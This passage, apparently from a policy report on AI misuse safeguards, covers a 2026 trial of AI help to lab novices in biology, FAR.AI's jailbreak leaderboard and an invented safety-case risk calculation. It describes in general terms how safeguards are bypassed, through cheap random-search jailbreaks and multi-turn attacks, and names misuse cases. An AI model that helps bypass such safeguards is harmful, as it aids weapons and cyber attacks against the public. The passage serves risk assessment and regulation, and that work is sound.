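Even free and accurate answers may not be enough if the remaining work is difficult. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI models and 77 to also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers.

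The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Together, their five tasks used a harmless virus to model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

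The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

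Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a later analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

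The trial estimates p₁ − p₀ from the earlier formula for novices with unrestricted help. The observed value was slightly negative. If the true value were zero, safeguards could not have prevented any successes, and Grok's low price would make no difference to this kind of risk.

But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level only if AI had raised the completion rate to about 20%, roughly three times the rate without it (own arithmetic). The upper end of the main result's interval corresponds to a completion rate of about 17% with AI, or 11 percentage points of uplift (own arithmetic). Even a small part of that uplift would be serious for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

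The trial ended more than nine months before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and newer models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences. The participants were also novices working alone for eight weeks, whereas a terrorist group might have years, or a trained biologist who needs help with only one step. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models couldn't turn most beginners into virologists, but it doesn't measure how much today's models would help.

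Physical work is a smaller barrier in some other domains. People can use tactical advice without a laboratory, which may be one reason Boko Haram found chatbots useful while novices with better models still struggled with biology. In cyberattacks, a model with tools can carry out many of the practical steps itself. An equally good jailbreak may therefore lead to harm more often in cyber than in biology, so it would be a mistake to treat the domains on FAR.AI's board as equally dangerous.

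### Turning red-team results into an estimate of risk

Developers can combine these links in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must achieve, then gather evidence, judge whether it is sufficient, and plan how to reassess it after release. Timm and colleagues say a full safety case needs deep risk modelling, which they did not attempt.

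*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes one way to connect safeguard testing to real-world risk. A hypothetical developer has red-teamers attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to get past them. The developer then uses a model to estimate how much the extra effort would discourage misuse, and keeps updating the result after release.

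An invented case shows how such a calculation could work. Suppose 200 people a year would seriously try to use a model for one kind of attack. Each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and a 0.3% chance with its full help. The developer then has to estimate how many would persist at each level of difficulty:

| Effort to find a jailbreak | Share who persist (invented) | People who get help | Extra attacks expected per year (own arithmetic) |
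|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 200 | 0.40 |
| 1 hour | 80% | 160 | 0.32 |
| 10 hours | 40% | 80 | 0.16 |
| 100 hours | 10% | 20 | 0.04 |

If red-teamers need 100 hours, the developer would expect one extra attack every 25 years. It could compare that figure with a limit it had set beforehand.

The calculation also shows how much fast repairs reduce risk. If someone published a jailbreak that others could apply in an hour, the expected rate would rise to 0.32 attacks a year. A fix within two weeks would limit the expected number of additional attacks to about 0.01, compared with 0.14 for a fix after six months (own arithmetic).

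The share of criminals who would keep trying to jailbreak the model is the least certain number in the estimate. Red-teamers can measure how long a jailbreak takes them, but not how many criminals would give up after ten hours. If 40% rather than 10% were willing to work for 100 hours, the estimate would be four times as high. A developer should therefore publish a range of results and show which assumptions affect it most.

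FAR.AI's results are more useful for rejecting a safety case than for supporting one. They would be only part of the evidence for a safety case, which must estimate the total effort of a realistic attacker, including adaptive attacks and replacement accounts. But for Gemini and Grok, a random search costing under $300 makes it hard for a developer to argue that jailbreaking its model takes great effort.

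A sound safety case for one system may also be a poor guide to total risk. In the invented example, 180 of the 200 people give up on the well-defended model. If half of them moved to an equally capable model with no effective safeguards, they would cause 0.18 extra attacks a year, raising the total from the developer's 0.04 to 0.22 (own arithmetic). Governments need the total, but each developer can confidently calculate only its own share.

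### Procurement and regulation

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes three uses for the Minimal Standard. Governments could require it when they buy AI systems, use it to decide where to spend limited testing budgets, and refer to it when they agree on international expectations. The post names no government that has adopted it.

Deciding where to spend test budgets is the best supported of these uses. Random search takes few resources and found large weaknesses in particular domains, so a government institute could use the results to press Google and SpaceXAI on their chemical, nuclear, explosive and cyber safeguards. It could then save its specialists for biology and for adaptive attacks on the systems that passed.

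The case for procurement is less direct because it relies on developers wanting to keep government sales, which they would lose if they failed the standard. A tax office's staff are unlikely to use Grok to build weapons, and criminals can use the public version whatever the office buys. A contract should therefore cover the public version and require a new test whenever the developer changes the model or its safeguards. It should also limit over-refusal, or a public health laboratory could end up with a model that won't discuss pathogens.

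Buyers also need to know that a pass under version 1.0 of FAR.AI's standard does not cover attacks that adapt over several turns. Amy Chang, Cisco's head of AI threat and security research, told Help Net Security that buyers and regulators should ask how a model holds up against such attacks (*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, 2026).

A minimum standard suits regulation better than a rank does. Some system always ranks last, even if all are well defended, and a developer can move up because a competitor got worse. A minimum standard also fits the weakest-model argument, because it puts pressure on the systems that attackers would choose.

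Anka Reuel, who studies AI policy at Stanford, thinks the measures that Anthropic and OpenAI use should be the default for all models. She notes that some companies clearly know how to stop at least the attacks FAR.AI tested, and asks why others do not. The results support her view that such protection is feasible, since two systems withstood every attack on the list. They do not show how much it would cost a smaller company or how many legitimate requests it would block. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge also wants layered defences to become standard practice, according to a statement in FAR.AI's press release.

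Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, expects that any major misuse incident in the near or medium term will "almost certainly" involve a system without state-of-the-art safeguards. This follows if attackers look for the easiest model to misuse that is capable enough. But the espionage campaign that used Claude shows that some attackers choose a developer with relatively strong protections. A company may also have state-of-the-art safeguards against biological misuse but poor ones against cyber misuse.

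Adam Gleave draws the strongest policy conclusion, calling reliance on voluntary commitments "nonsense" and wanting standards imposed from outside. His organisation, FAR.AI, would gain influence if governments adopted its standard, but the July results support his point that voluntary effort has produced very uneven protection. They give less support to writing FAR.AI's list of attacks into law, because developers could train against a fixed list and lawmakers might take years to change it. A law could instead require resistance to readily available attacks and let a technical body update the test.

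Such a rule would also have to specify which models it covers. If it applied only to hosted models from American companies, an attacker could turn to DeepSeek, which Boko Haram has already used, or download an open-weight model. Regulators could base the threshold on dangerous capabilities rather than on company or country, and require developers of open-weight models to show before release that the weights do not provide serious uplift. They would still need other governments to do the same, since a downloaded model works just as well in a country without the rule.
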